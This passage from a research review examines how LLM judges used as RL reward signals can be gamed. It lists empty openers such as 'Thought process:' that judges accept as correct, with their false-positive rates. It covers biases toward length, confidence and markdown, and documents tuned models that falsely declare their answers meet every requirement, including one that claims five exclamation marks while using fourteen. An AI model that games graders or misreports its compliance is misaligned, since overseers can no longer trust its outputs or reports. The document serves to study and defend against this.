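| o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1 | 11.5 |

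Omni-Judge, General-Verifier and Multi-sub RM are specialised judges trained to compare answers with references. Only Multi-sub RM resisted consistently. General-Verifier has a low average, but it accepted "Thought process:" as the answer to 87 per cent of the AIME problems. The second column of figures matters more for training than the first, because a tuned model needs only one response that works.

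Which response works best depends on the judge. These are the false-positive rates on MATH for four of them, in per cent:

| Entire answer | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4o | o1 | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A space | 70.0 | 29.0 | 8.5 | 57.7 |
| A full stop | 78.6 | 7.3 | 1.1 | 22.3 |
| A comma | 77.3 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 9.6 |
| A colon | 86.6 | 10.0 | 6.4 | 53.6 |
| "Thought process:" | 87.8 | 22.3 | 10.8 | 23.8 |
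| "Let's solve this problem step by step." | 86.1 | 42.6 | 15.2 | 44.5 |
| "Solution" | 88.6 | 35.9 | 9.9 | 32.2 |
| "Solution" in Chinese | 87.4 | 24.5 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| "Solution" in Japanese | 55.1 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 4.1 |
| "Solution" in Spanish | 69.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.8 |

Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space more often than any of the words, while GPT-4o and o1 were most vulnerable to the long opener. A list of banned phrases would not solve the problem, because others are easy to find. The researchers searched a large body of text for phrases close in meaning to the English ones and quickly found new phrases that worked on GPT-4o, including a variant of the long opener that it accepted for half the GSM8K questions.

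The usual test of a judge, agreement with people on ordinary answers, did not reveal these failures. Zhao and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Five of the researchers graded 500 answers by hand, and Qwen2.5-72B's kappa with their majority verdict was 0.88, close to GPT-4o's 0.90. Yet Qwen2.5-72B accepted two thirds of the empty responses. A company that followed the providers' advice and compared its judge with human experts would miss the flaw unless its sample included a few empty answers.

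Larger judges were not reliably harder to fool. Among seven Qwen2.5 judges, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the smallest accepted the fewest empty responses, but it was a poor judge overall, with a kappa of only 0.10 against GPT-4o. False positives rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. A mid-sized judge therefore looks like the best choice within the Qwen2.5 family. This may not hold for other families, since Llama-3-8B was almost as easy to fool as Llama-3-70B.

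### Does the judge solve the problem itself?

Zhao and colleagues noticed that Claude 4 sometimes did not follow the instruction to compare the submitted answer with the reference. Instead, it solved the question itself and compared its own result with the reference. If the two match, a judge that does this returns yes whatever the submitted answer contains. The researchers seldom saw this in other models, but they suspect that large judges generally tend to do it.

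As a partial test, they removed the question from the prompt, leaving the judge only the answer and the reference. Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate fell from 87.6 to 0.0 per cent on GSM8K, 78.7 to 2.8 on MATH and 54.0 to 0.0 on AIME. On NaturalReasoning it fell only from 62.3 to 50.1, so the judge still accepted half the empty responses when it had no problem to solve. The test also cannot distinguish a judge that solves the problem from one that merely finds the reference a plausible answer, because both need to see the question.

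Another of their experiments, which they ran to test a possible defence, bears on the hypothesis. They let four judges write out their reasoning before the verdict, and took the majority verdict of five attempts. If judges solve the problems themselves, they should accept empty responses most often on GSM8K, where their own answers usually match the reference, and least often on AIME, where they often get the problem wrong.

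| Judge | GSM8K: one word → with reasoning (%) | MATH (%) | AIME (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8 → 87.6 | 22.1 → 51.6 | 3.9 → 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.6 → 95.5 | 78.7 → 81.0 | 54.0 → 38.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 79.1 → 77.9 | 85.6 → 42.5 | 82.0 → 7.9 |
| Llama-3-70B | 83.4 → 96.7 | 87.7 → 82.8 | 89.1 → 57.4 |

When they reason in writing, all four judges show the expected order. The one-word verdicts are harder to explain by supposing that the judge solves the problem itself. Llama-3-8B accepted 82 per cent of the empty responses on AIME, and a model of that size could not have solved most of those problems without writing any working. Claude 4, the judge that prompted the hypothesis, shows the reverse order, with rates of 4.7 per cent on GSM8K, 25.6 on MATH and 28.2 on AIME. Judges that reason in writing may well be solving the problem, but something else must account for many of the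 one-word verdicts. Zhao and colleagues leave the mechanism to future work.

Having the judge write out its reasoning had mixed results as a defence. Across all five test sets, it lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average from 66.8 to 50.9 per cent but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6 to 40.4. OpenAI's judge format asks for a list of reasoning steps, so whether it helps against empty answers depends on the judge. Removing the question worked better, and the researchers recommend it for mathematics. The refund company could not do this, because its judge needs the customer's message to tell whether a reply addresses it.

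### Training the judge to reject openers

As a remedy, Zhao and colleagues added empty answers to a judge's training data. They started with 160,000 existing examples, each with a question, a reference answer, a model's answer and a yes-or-no label. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step solutions and kept only the first sentence of each, typically a statement of what the solver was about to work out. They labelled all 20,000 sentences "no" and fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on the combined data. They named the resulting judges Master-RMs (RM stands for reward model).

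The two Master-RMs had average false-positive rates of 0.1 and 0.8 per cent, and their highest rates for any response on any test set were 2.9 and 5.4 per cent. None of the ten test responses had appeared in the training data. The judges also agreed closely with GPT-4o on 2,500 ordinary answers, with a kappa of 0.91 for the smaller and 0.89 for the larger, so they had not simply learned to reject everything. On the 500 answers that the researchers graded by hand, the smaller judge and GPT-4o each had a kappa of 0.90 with the researchers' grades, and the larger judge had 0.87.

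It is less clear how much the truncated solutions contributed. Multi-sub RM, whose developers also built the original 160,000 examples, already averaged only 1.1 per cent without the truncated solutions. Li and colleagues later tested both judges and found little difference. When they counted a question as a failure if any of the ten responses fooled the judge, Master-RM failed on at most 0.02 per cent of questions in any test set and Multi-sub RM on at most 0.63 per cent. They also tried a much larger collection of short strings, found by searching other judges' likely outputs. At least one of these fooled Master-RM on 9.6 per cent of MATH questions and Multi-sub RM on 10.8 per cent. Most of the resistance seems to come from fine-tuning on ordinary grading examples, with the truncated solutions mainly removing the few remaining failures on responses like the original ten.

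Gupta and Joshi note that Zhao and colleagues tested Master-RM only on fixed responses and did not train a model against it. Li and colleagues ran that kind of test on a similar remedy. They fine-tuned the Qwen3-30B judge on the strings they had discovered and repeated their GRPO experiments. None of the twenty runs collapsed, compared with eight of twenty before. Gupta and Joshi report that the average number of false positives during training fell from 655 to 42. A new search still found strings that fooled the hardened judges 8.75 to 31 per cent of the time.

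Customers who must choose a judge from a provider's list cannot retrain it, but an answer with no content is one of the few exploits that code can catch easily. The refund company could multiply the judge's score by a check that returns 0 when the reply doesn't contain the refund amount, so a reply of "Thought process:" would score 0.

### Newer judges and rubrics

Zhao and colleagues tested judges from 2025 or earlier on a narrow task, in which the judge was given a reference answer and returned a single yes-or-no verdict. No one seems to have published a test of their ten responses on closed judges released in 2026, or on a rubric with several criteria.

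Li and colleagues come closest to replicating Zhao and colleagues' results for open-weight judges. They submitted the same ten responses to six general-purpose judges, including Qwen3-30B, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-4B. At least one response fooled Qwen3-30B on 79 to 98 per cent of questions, depending on the test set. The ranges were 33 to 99 per cent for Llama-3.3-70B and 42 to 92 per cent for Gemma-3-4B. These rates count a question if any of the ten responses fooled the judge, so they will be higher than Zhao and colleagues' averages for the same judge. Even so, Llama-3.3-70B's 33 per cent on AIME is well below the average of 89 per cent for the older Llama-3-70B, which suggests some improvement on that test set. The two teams got different results for the specialised judges, possibly because they prompted them differently. In Li and colleagues' tests, the ten responses almost never fooled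 Omni-Judge or General-Verifier.

Li and colleagues also appended their strings to wrong solutions instead of replacing the solutions. The success rate was 58.1 per cent on Omni-Judge, 27.5 on Llama-3.2-3B, at most 23 on the Qwen and Gemma judges, and zero on Master-RM and Multi-sub RM. The strings also worked on a 70-billion-parameter judge that scores from 1 to 5 instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. It gave at least a 4 to 37.7 per cent of a set of inferior answers, and to 80.9 per cent when the researchers used the strings.

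The closest evidence on rubrics comes from *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026), which uses the term "vacuous credit" for cases in which a judge marks a criterion as met although the answer lacks the required information or action. In one example, a patient with a stent asks how often to return for check-ups and whether the answer depends on the region. One criterion is that the model asks where the patient lives. The model says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

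To measure how often this happens, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met the criterion, leaving only the general statements. GPT-4o-mini still awarded the criterion in 82.0 per cent of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8 per cent. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted general statements and kept the required content, the two judges kept 93.1 and 95.0 per cent of the awards. Answers therefore lost surprisingly little credit when the required content was removed. If GPT-5.5 sometimes missed part of that content, the true rates of vacuous credit would be lower. The edited answers also still contained relevant medical advice, so the experiment does not show that GPT-5.4-mini would give credit to an answer consisting only of a colon.

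To fix this, Fan and Yoon have the judge give each criterion three scores, for whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present and whether the evidence supports it. They use only the lowest score. Their full training method has several other parts, and removing just these evidence checks lowered the results by 1.22 points on a difficult subset of HealthBench and by 2.59 points on a dental imaging test.

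An empty answer can also earn rubric credit even when the judge makes no error. The judge prompt in *CoCA* (2026), a paper on rubric-based training, gives the example of an answer about apples, which meets the criterion "Does not mention strawberries". A blank answer would meet it too. In *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing models for dangerous capabilities, a turn with no content scored near full marks on all four parts of a rubric for defence.

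Suppose the refund company adds a fourth criterion, with a weight of 0.7, that the reply promises no compensation beyond the refund. The weights now add up to 2.7, and a blank reply scores 0.7 / 2.7, or about 0.26. A reply that apologises, states the wrong amount, gives no date and offers a voucher scores 0.3 / 2.7, or about 0.11. If most of the model's early replies are like that one, GRPO will favour the blank reply even though the judge applies the rubric correctly every time.

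## Do tuned models grow longer and more confident because judges prefer it?

A simple code check can catch a blank reply, but it is less useful for catching one that is twice as long as necessary or states a guess as fact, because good replies can also be long and confident. Anyone who blames the judge when a tuned model's answers grow longer and more confident is making two claims. The first is that the judge gives higher scores to longer or more confident answers of equal quality. The second is that training against the judge makes the answers longer or more confident.

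Judges may prefer longer, more confident answers without causing tuned models to produce them. The preference may be small compared with the real differences between sampled answers, or the model may seldom vary its length or confidence. Answers can also grow longer under an unbiased judge, for example when the rubric gives credit for every extra point covered.

### Padding and completeness

Longer answers are often better. A judge should prefer a refund reply that gives the amount and the payment date over a shorter one that gives only the amount. A test for length bias therefore needs pairs in which the longer answer contains no more information than the shorter one.

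*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges on two sets of answer pairs. For the first set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 50 answers averaging 64 words, then expanded them to an average of 178 words without adding facts. The second set paired 25 full answers, averaging 485 words, with copies cut to about 40 per cent of their length. The judges compared the two answers in each pair and could declare a tie.

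A judge that scores only length should choose the longer answer in both the padded pairs and the cut pairs. A judge that scores only quality should choose the full answer over the cut one, but call the padded pairs ties or choose the shorter answer. Only the padded pairs can distinguish these two judges. The cut pairs rule out a third possibility, a judge that chooses short answers regardless of what they leave out.

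The bias score is the share of padded pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. A judge with no preference scores 0.

| Judge | Length bias, plain prompt | With written reasoning | With reasoning and criteria | Full answer chosen over cut one, plain prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100 |
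| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100 |

With the plain prompt, Llama and the two Gemini models favoured padding, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude leaned towards the shorter answer. Claude's −0.12 amounts to six pairs out of 50 and could be chance, while Llama's +0.44 amounts to 22 pairs and is unlikely to be chance. In 16 of the 50 pairs, Gemini's "expansion" came out shorter than the original. Soumik scored every pair by actual length, so in those 16 the original counted as the longer answer.

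The middle columns matter more to someone building a grader. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict, GPT-4o went from near neutral (−0.04) to favouring the longer answer by 13 pairs out of 50 (+0.26). OpenAI's judge format also asks for reasoning steps, so the second figure may be a better guide to GPT-4o's behaviour as a grader. All five judges favoured longer answers under the last prompt, which added five criteria, including completeness and reasoning depth, and ran each comparison in both orders. Soumik suggests that more elaborate prompts may lead judges to see the longer answer as more thorough.

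That last prompt also raised Claude's agreement with human preferences from 58.0 to 69.5 per cent on MT-Bench, a set of human-labelled comparisons. A company that chose its judge prompt by how often the judge agreed with people, as the providers recommend, could therefore choose one that makes the judge favour longer answers.

These tests compared two answers, whereas a grader usually scores each answer alone. A judge that picks the padded reply in a direct comparison might give both replies the same score. The tests also date from April to June 2025, so they don't cover judges released since.

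### Does training make answers longer?

Some of the most direct evidence on training comes from runs against a trained reward model, which scores answers without reading a rubric. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps on general-purpose prompts, using Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the reward model and four random seeds per setting. With no correction for length, the average answer grew from 192 tokens to 204 (95 per cent confidence interval 194 to 212).

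This increase is small, and the training set-up may have limited it. The researchers capped answers at 256 tokens during training, so a model that already wrote 192-token answers had little room to lengthen them. The reward model may also have rewarded length less than older ones did.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the one from the GRPO runs. They used school-level mathematics problems, where an answer can get longer without becoming more correct. Each problem had a correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length, and a verbose version of the correct answer, which averaged 477 words. They checked whether each reward model still scored the verbose version above the wrong answer.

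An older model based on DeBERTa, a small language model, did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise, but chose correctly far more often when it was verbose. Several of the newer models had the opposite fault, and more often preferred a concise wrong answer to a verbose correct one. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect. A model trained against one of these newer scorers might learn to write too little.

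Finished chatbots also differ widely in how much they write. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) gave 76 models 304 prompts that need only a short answer, such as a request for the capital of Australia. They counted the characters each model wrote beyond the shortest sufficient answer, and the models' medians varied by an order of magnitude. The comparison cannot show how much of this variation comes from judges, because the models also differ in their data, training methods and developers' taste.

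Borisov and colleagues also describe earlier work in which models wrote more when uncertain. If some of the extra words express doubt, a grader that penalises length will discourage expressions of doubt as well as padding.

### Confident tone

A refund reply can promise that the money "will arrive on Friday" or say that it "should arrive by Friday, though your bank may take longer". If the company does not control the bank, the second version is more accurate. The question is whether a judge gives the first a higher score for its tone. (A reply that asserts its own quality is doing something different, even if it sounds just as confident.)

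Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested five open-weight judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The judges compared two summaries of the same document. The researchers then rewrote one summary in a more assertive tone without changing its facts, and measured how much the share of verdicts in its favour increased. They tried three kinds of judge prompt:

| Judge prompt | Gain from assertive tone (percentage points) | Gain from padding (percentage points) |
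|---|---|---|
| Choose the better summary and explain why | 4–11 | 4–11 |
| Consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, then choose | 8–14 | 9–14 |
| Write notes with quotations, score from the notes alone, then choose | 0–2 | 0–2 |

Each range covers the five judges. Adding criteria made the judges easier to sway, even by padding, although conciseness was one of the four criteria. Tapwal and colleagues think an assertive tone earns undeserved credit under criteria such as fluency. The judges' explanations also tended to echo the planted feature. In the test of assertive tone, 50 to 70 per cent did so under the criteria prompt. A customer who reads a judge's reasoning may therefore find a plausible case for the confident answer but no sign that the judge chose it for its tone.

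The third prompt worked best, perhaps partly because it produced so many ties. It led to ties on 82 to 94 per cent of pairs with nothing planted in them, which left few verdicts to shift. Ties cannot be the whole explanation, because the criteria prompt also produced them in 71 to 84 per cent of cases but was the easiest to sway. Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals and tested only small judges on a single task.

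The opposite of an assertive tone is a hedge. Tapwal and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lee and colleagues, in which language-model judges penalised expressions of uncertainty and human evaluators did not. Fein and colleagues measured the penalty in their five reward models by comparing "The answer is" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". They argue that a good scorer should rank four possible answers in this order:

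1. a direct correct answer
2. a hedged correct answer
3. a hedged wrong answer
4. a direct wrong answer.

All five reward models scored wrong answers higher when they were stated directly than when they were hedged. When the correct answer was the hedged one, their accuracy in choosing it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6 per cent.

Models did not become more overconfident in the GRPO runs without a length correction, even though the reward model was one of the five that penalised hedging. Lamparth and colleagues asked each model 1,000 trivia questions and had it state the probability that its answer was right. Average stated confidence was 81 per cent before training and 80 per cent afterwards, and accuracy was 56 per cent both times. Expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across bands of confidence, went from 0.26 to 0.25.

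These runs made calibration worse in only one condition, when the researchers added a penalty on length. In the others, the model was already overconfident by 25 points, and 600 steps may have been too few to move it further. Longer answers may also become more assertive in tone while the probability stated on a trivia question stays the same.

### Headings and lists

Markdown uses plain-text marks to produce headings, bullet points and bold type. Soumik tested whether the five judges prefer markdown to ordinary prose with the same content by having them compare 50 pairs in both orders. On the same scale as the length scores, the preference for markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude, +0.40 for Llama and +0.10 for GPT-4o. Every judge except Llama had a stronger preference for markdown than for or against length.

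Markdown can make an answer easier to read, so a preference for it is not necessarily a bias. Soumik and a volunteer went through 30 of the pairs and chose the version they would rather read and use. They chose markdown 57 per cent of the time and agreed on only about half the pairs. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose markdown 97 per cent of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90, Claude 83, Llama 73 and GPT-4o 53. Two people are a very small sample, but the gap between them and the Gemini models is too wide to be explained by sample size.

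The preference for markdown depended on the subject. On mathematics questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose markdown every time. On creative writing, Claude had no overall preference and GPT-4o preferred prose, with a score of −0.45. Each of these figures is based on 20 comparisons. A refund letter is more like creative writing than a mathematical solution, so the averages may overstate the risk to the refund company.

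Asking the judges to write out their reasoning lowered Claude's score for markdown from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60. The same change moved Claude from favouring shorter answers to slightly favouring longer ones. A company that adjusted its prompt to fix markdown bias would need to test again for length bias.

Soumik compared whole answers in markdown with whole answers in prose, which does not show how much a heading or a list contributes by itself, and did not test citations. Tapwal and colleagues cite 2024 work by Chen and colleagues that found language-model judges vulnerable to formatting and to signs of authority, which would include an unnecessary citation.

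The closest evidence about the effect on training comes from CHERRL, in which Wang and colleagues planted a layout bonus that their model learned to exploit on one of the two datasets. That bonus was large, and a judge's own bias toward bullet points may raise scores much less.

Formatting has a simple remedy, unlike length and tone. Soumik recommends putting all answers into the same format before judging them. A Bedrock customer could do this by having the Lambda function strip the markdown from each reply before sending it to the judge. The judge then couldn't reward formatting, but it also couldn't penalize the tuned model for starting to put headings in letters to customers, so the company would need a separate check for that.

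### Penalising length

Nobody can strip the length out of an answer, so the obvious remedy is to charge for it. Lamparth and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward model's score:

$$\tilde{R}(x,y) = R_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n_{\text{tok}}(y)}{100}$$

Here $R_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score, $n_{\text{tok}}$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. When $\lambda$ is 8, an extra 50 tokens increase an answer's penalty by 4 points. They trained four models at each of three settings, and $\lambda$ was 0 in the runs without a correction.

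| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy, MMLU (%) | 60 | 61 | 61 | 62 |
| Open-ended accuracy, TriviaQA (%) | 56 | 56 | 52 | 41 |
| Average stated confidence (%) | 81 | 80 | 82 | 84 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened answers as intended. At the higher setting, the models also became much less accurate on trivia questions and slightly more confident. Their stated confidence became less informative, as the probability that a correct answer carried higher confidence than a wrong one (the AUROC) fell from 0.72 to 0.65. Checking only length and the multiple-choice test would have missed these problems.

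Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, meaning that correcting one bias shifts training pressure onto another feature. Their explanation is that hedges take up words, so a length penalty discourages hedging, and reward models already give higher scores to answers that sound confident. The runs without the penalty stayed at their starting level, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the damage. The evidence for the explanation is weaker. Between the first and last settings, the gap between confidence and accuracy widened from 24 points to 43, but lower accuracy accounts for 15 of those 19 points and higher confidence for only 4. It is not obvious why rewarding confident answers would make a model less accurate on trivia.

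The size of the loss is also uncertain. With only four seeds, the 95 per cent interval for trivia accuracy at the highest penalty ran from 29 to 52 per cent. The top of that range is still slightly below the 53 to 58 per cent for training without a penalty. Sycophancy, measured by how often a model changed its answer when the user questioned it, did not change significantly.

### How a correction can backfire

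A simplified model from the same paper shows how removing a bias can lower quality. Suppose that a judge's score is the sum of an answer's length, confidence and quality, and that only quality matters to the customer. Measure each feature in standard deviations from its average in the starting model's answers. Now remove length from the score. If the features follow a normal distribution, then compared with training on the uncorrected score, the average of any other feature $j$ changes by

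$$\Delta_j = -\frac{\rho_{\text{length},\,j}}{\beta}$$

where $\rho_{\text{length},\,j}$ is the correlation between length and that feature in the starting model's answers, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

Suppose the length of the refund model's replies has a correlation of 0.5 with quality, because longer replies tend to include the payment date, and −0.3 with confidence, because qualifications take space. If $\beta$ is 1, removing the judge's preference for length makes the tuned model's replies 0.5 standard deviations worse and 0.3 standard deviations more confident than they would have been under the biased judge. Quality falls because the bias had been making the replies more complete.

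The same correction can help one model and harm another, depending on the starting model's habits. Lamparth and colleagues prove this by constructing four starting models and keeping the judge, the correction and the set of test answers the same. The correction improves quality for the first two models and lowers it for the last two. It also shifts another bias in the second and third. Any test that scores the fixed set of answers gives the same result in all four cases, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer.

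Length also correlates with features less obvious than hedging. The same researchers examined 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit users who had asked whether they were in the wrong. In every case, other users had decided that they were. Answers that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. On questions like these, penalising length would tend to favour answers that tell people what they want to hear.

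### Correcting the scorer itself

A fixed penalty per token is crude, and other researchers have tried to remove the length preference from the scores more precisely. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a method by Huang and colleagues that estimates how reward rises with length across a whole collection of answers and subtracts that trend. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, it cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models. Among answers to the same prompt, however, all four of the newer models now favoured shorter answers, and for three of them this preference was stronger than their original length preference, whichever direction that had taken. GRPO compares answers only within a prompt, so a customer who checks the correlation across the whole file isn't measuring the length preference that affects training.

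Fein and colleagues worked inside the reward model. They recorded its internal activations (the numbers it computes while reading an answer) for verbose and concise versions of the same correct answers. The difference between the two averages gives a direction $\mathbf{p}$, scaled to length 1, that roughly represents verbosity. They then removed that component from the activations $\mathbf{h}$ before the model computed its score:

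$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

The correction narrowed the score gap between verbose and concise answers, both in the reward model that favoured length and in those that penalised it. It also reduced the penalty on hedging. When the corrected reward models chose the best of 64 answers to each mathematics problem, average accuracy rose from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent. But average accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, fell from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent.

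The method failed on sycophancy. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the five reward models favoured that answer in 24 to 63 per cent of cases, even on questions they otherwise got right. Removing a direction for agreement also made the models less willing to agree with users who were right. When Lamparth and colleagues re-tested the length correction, it helped with four of the five reward models but lowered true quality with the fifth.

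Customers of hosted services cannot use this method, because it needs access to the scorer's activations and a reward model that turns them directly into a score. They can still follow the advice on measurement. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections for biases in preference training and found that none reported enough to show that the bias had disappeared rather than moved elsewhere. They recommend training or selecting with the corrected score, then measuring quality, length, confidence and sycophancy in the resulting answers. For the refund company, that would mean running one short job with the length penalty and one without, then asking the support managers to compare the two sets of replies for length, missing dates and unjustified promises.

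## Do tuned models learn to echo the rubric and declare that they have met it?

Some tuned models learn to write about the grading, whereas a long or overconfident refund reply is still about the refund. These models repeat the rubric's words, turn its criteria into headings, or announce that the answer meets every requirement (self-declared compliance). In CHERRL, Wang and colleagues gave their model a bonus for praising itself, but other researchers have seen the same behavior without such a bonus.

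The refund company scores replies on three weighted criteria: whether the reply states the amount in the order record (1.0), says when the money will arrive (0.7) and apologises (0.3). The table shows an honest reply and three imitations.

| Kind of reply | Text | Score it deserves |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | "We're sorry your kettle arrived broken. We have refunded $38 to your card, and it should arrive within five working days." | 1.0 |
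| Rubric's words without the substance | "We apologise for the trouble. Your refund amount matches the order record, and we know how much the arrival of your money matters." | 0.15 |
| Criteria as headings | "Apology: we are sorry for the trouble. Refund amount: as stated in the order record. Arrival of money: in line with our schedule." | 0.15 |
| Self-declared compliance | "We're sorry about your kettle and have dealt with your refund. This reply is accurate and complete." | 0.15 |

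The three imitations apologise but tell the customer nothing else useful, so each deserves 0.3 / 2.0 = 0.15. If the judge mistakes their wording for the facts, each scores 1.0, the same as the honest reply.

Graders written in code can have the same weakness. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) describes a prompt that asks for a one-sentence restaurant review using "delicious" at least five times. An answer that just repeats the word passes a keyword count without reviewing anything.

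### How can a model learn a rubric it never sees?

Only the judge reads the rubric. Because the tuned model's score depends on it, however, wording that suits the rubric becomes more common anyway.

The refund company's original rubric lists "accuracy, completeness and professional tone" as the criteria for every request. With 300 requests, four replies to each and ten passes through the data, the judge scores 12,000 replies for the same three qualities. If including the phrase "a complete and accurate summary of your refund" raises the score slightly on one request, it will probably raise scores on the others too, and the training updates that favor the phrase will accumulate.

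Separate rubrics for each prompt give a copied phrase less chance to spread. A criterion about a missing kettle lid may reward the words "kettle lid", but those words earn nothing in a reply about a late parcel. All such rubrics do contain requirements of some kind, so a general sentence like "this reply meets all your requirements" could earn credit on any of them. On this reasoning, a single rubric should encourage keyword copying, and separate rubrics should encourage self-declared compliance. (One way to vary a rubric is to remove criteria at random during training, as in *Rubric Dropout* (2026).)

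No one seems to have compared the two arrangements directly, but the reasoning fits the training runs described below, which mostly used separate rubrics and mostly produced general claims.

The prompt can also reveal the criteria. If a user asks for five jokes about the numbers one to ten, the rubric will contain much the same requirements, and the model can restate the request as a list of things it has done. Example answers can reveal the criteria too, if the person or model that wrote them had read the rubric.

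### Self-evaluation in ordinary training

In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 4 Maverick, a large open-weight model from Meta, to follow complicated instructions. Each prompt had its own rubric, and an answer earned 1 if the judge passed it on every criterion and 0 otherwise. Early in the experiments, the model began to add remarks such as "all instructions are followed" and "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!" If the judge treated such a remark as proof that the answer met every criterion, the answer would earn 1.

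One of their prompts asks for an invitation to a dragon-themed birthday party with only five exclamation marks. A model trained against an ordinary judge wrote an invitation with 14, stated that it had used five, and then rewrote the invitation several times. A model trained against a judge that the researchers had fine-tuned on human gradings wrote a single invitation with no commentary, and so made no false claim, but it still broke the limit by using ten exclamation marks.

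He and colleagues give examples but no rates. Liu and Wang (2026) counted such cases in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO against several judges, then tested the resulting models on the 541 prompts of IFEval, whose instructions code can check. The judges included Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM, which compare answers in pairs, and Liu and Wang's own judge, ReVeR, which can run Python programs.

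| Judge used in training | Answers ending in a summary or self-assessment | Of these, explicit claims of compliance | IFEval, strict (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 10 | 1 | 72.1 | 52.9 |
| Rubric-RM-8B | 17 | 1 | 75.0 | 56.0 |
| Rubric-ARM-8B | 133 | 56 | 63.4 | 62.0 |
| ReVeR, two versions | At most 23 | At most 2 | 76.0 | 52.5–56.0 |

The model trained against Rubric-ARM followed fewer instructions than before training but did best on Arena-Hard, which a language model grades. Adjusting for style cut its lead there over the starting model from 9.1 points to 2.5.

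The closing remarks may have broken some instructions. IFEval also has a looser score, which ignores faults that disappear when the first or last line is removed. On that score the Rubric-ARM model reached 75.4 per cent, slightly above the starting model's 74.5. But closing remarks are unlikely to be the only problem, because the model also fell from 51.7 to 39.3 per cent on MulDimIF, another test of instruction following.

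A customer would have had little warning of the hacking, because judges are usually tested on how often they agree with preference labels, and the judge that led to hacking, Rubric-ARM, scored higher on that test. It agreed with the labels 66.3 per cent of the time on average, compared with 63.9 per cent for Rubric-RM.

### Claims learned from example answers

*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed measurements. The team, which is not the one behind CHERRL, trained small open-weight models on science questions, each with its own rubric, and used Qwen3-32B as the judge.

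Two models that did not see the rubric learned from a larger model, the teacher. The teacher had the rubric and was told to maximise its score without mentioning the rubric. One model went through supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers before reinforcement learning. The other learned by on-policy distillation, in which the model in training writes its own answers and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token.

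After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a keyword search flagged references to the rubric or claims of correctness in 75.2 per cent of answers from the model that had imitated finished answers, compared with 1.7 per cent from the distilled model.

One question asked for a derivation in statistical physics. The imitating model wrote that it had presented the derivation, that its answer was at least 7,000 words long, and that the response "meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave it full marks, while the distilled model, which wrote out actual formulas, scored 0.648.

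Wang, Shi and colleagues then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, with new instructions to give no credit for claims alone and to quote the text that met each criterion. The imitating model's average over all its answers fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The distilled model's average fell only from 0.894 to 0.889, but we can infer little from this about its unflagged answers, because more than 98 per cent of its answers kept their original scores.

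The two methods differed much less on held-out questions, where GPT-4o-mini graded every answer under a similarly strict prompt. At 7 billion parameters, the imitating model scored 0.815 and the distilled one 0.829. At 3 billion, they scored 0.682 and 0.735. These results may come from checkpoints where the habit was less advanced. Either way, the fall from 0.830 to 0.404 is not a typical result of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning.

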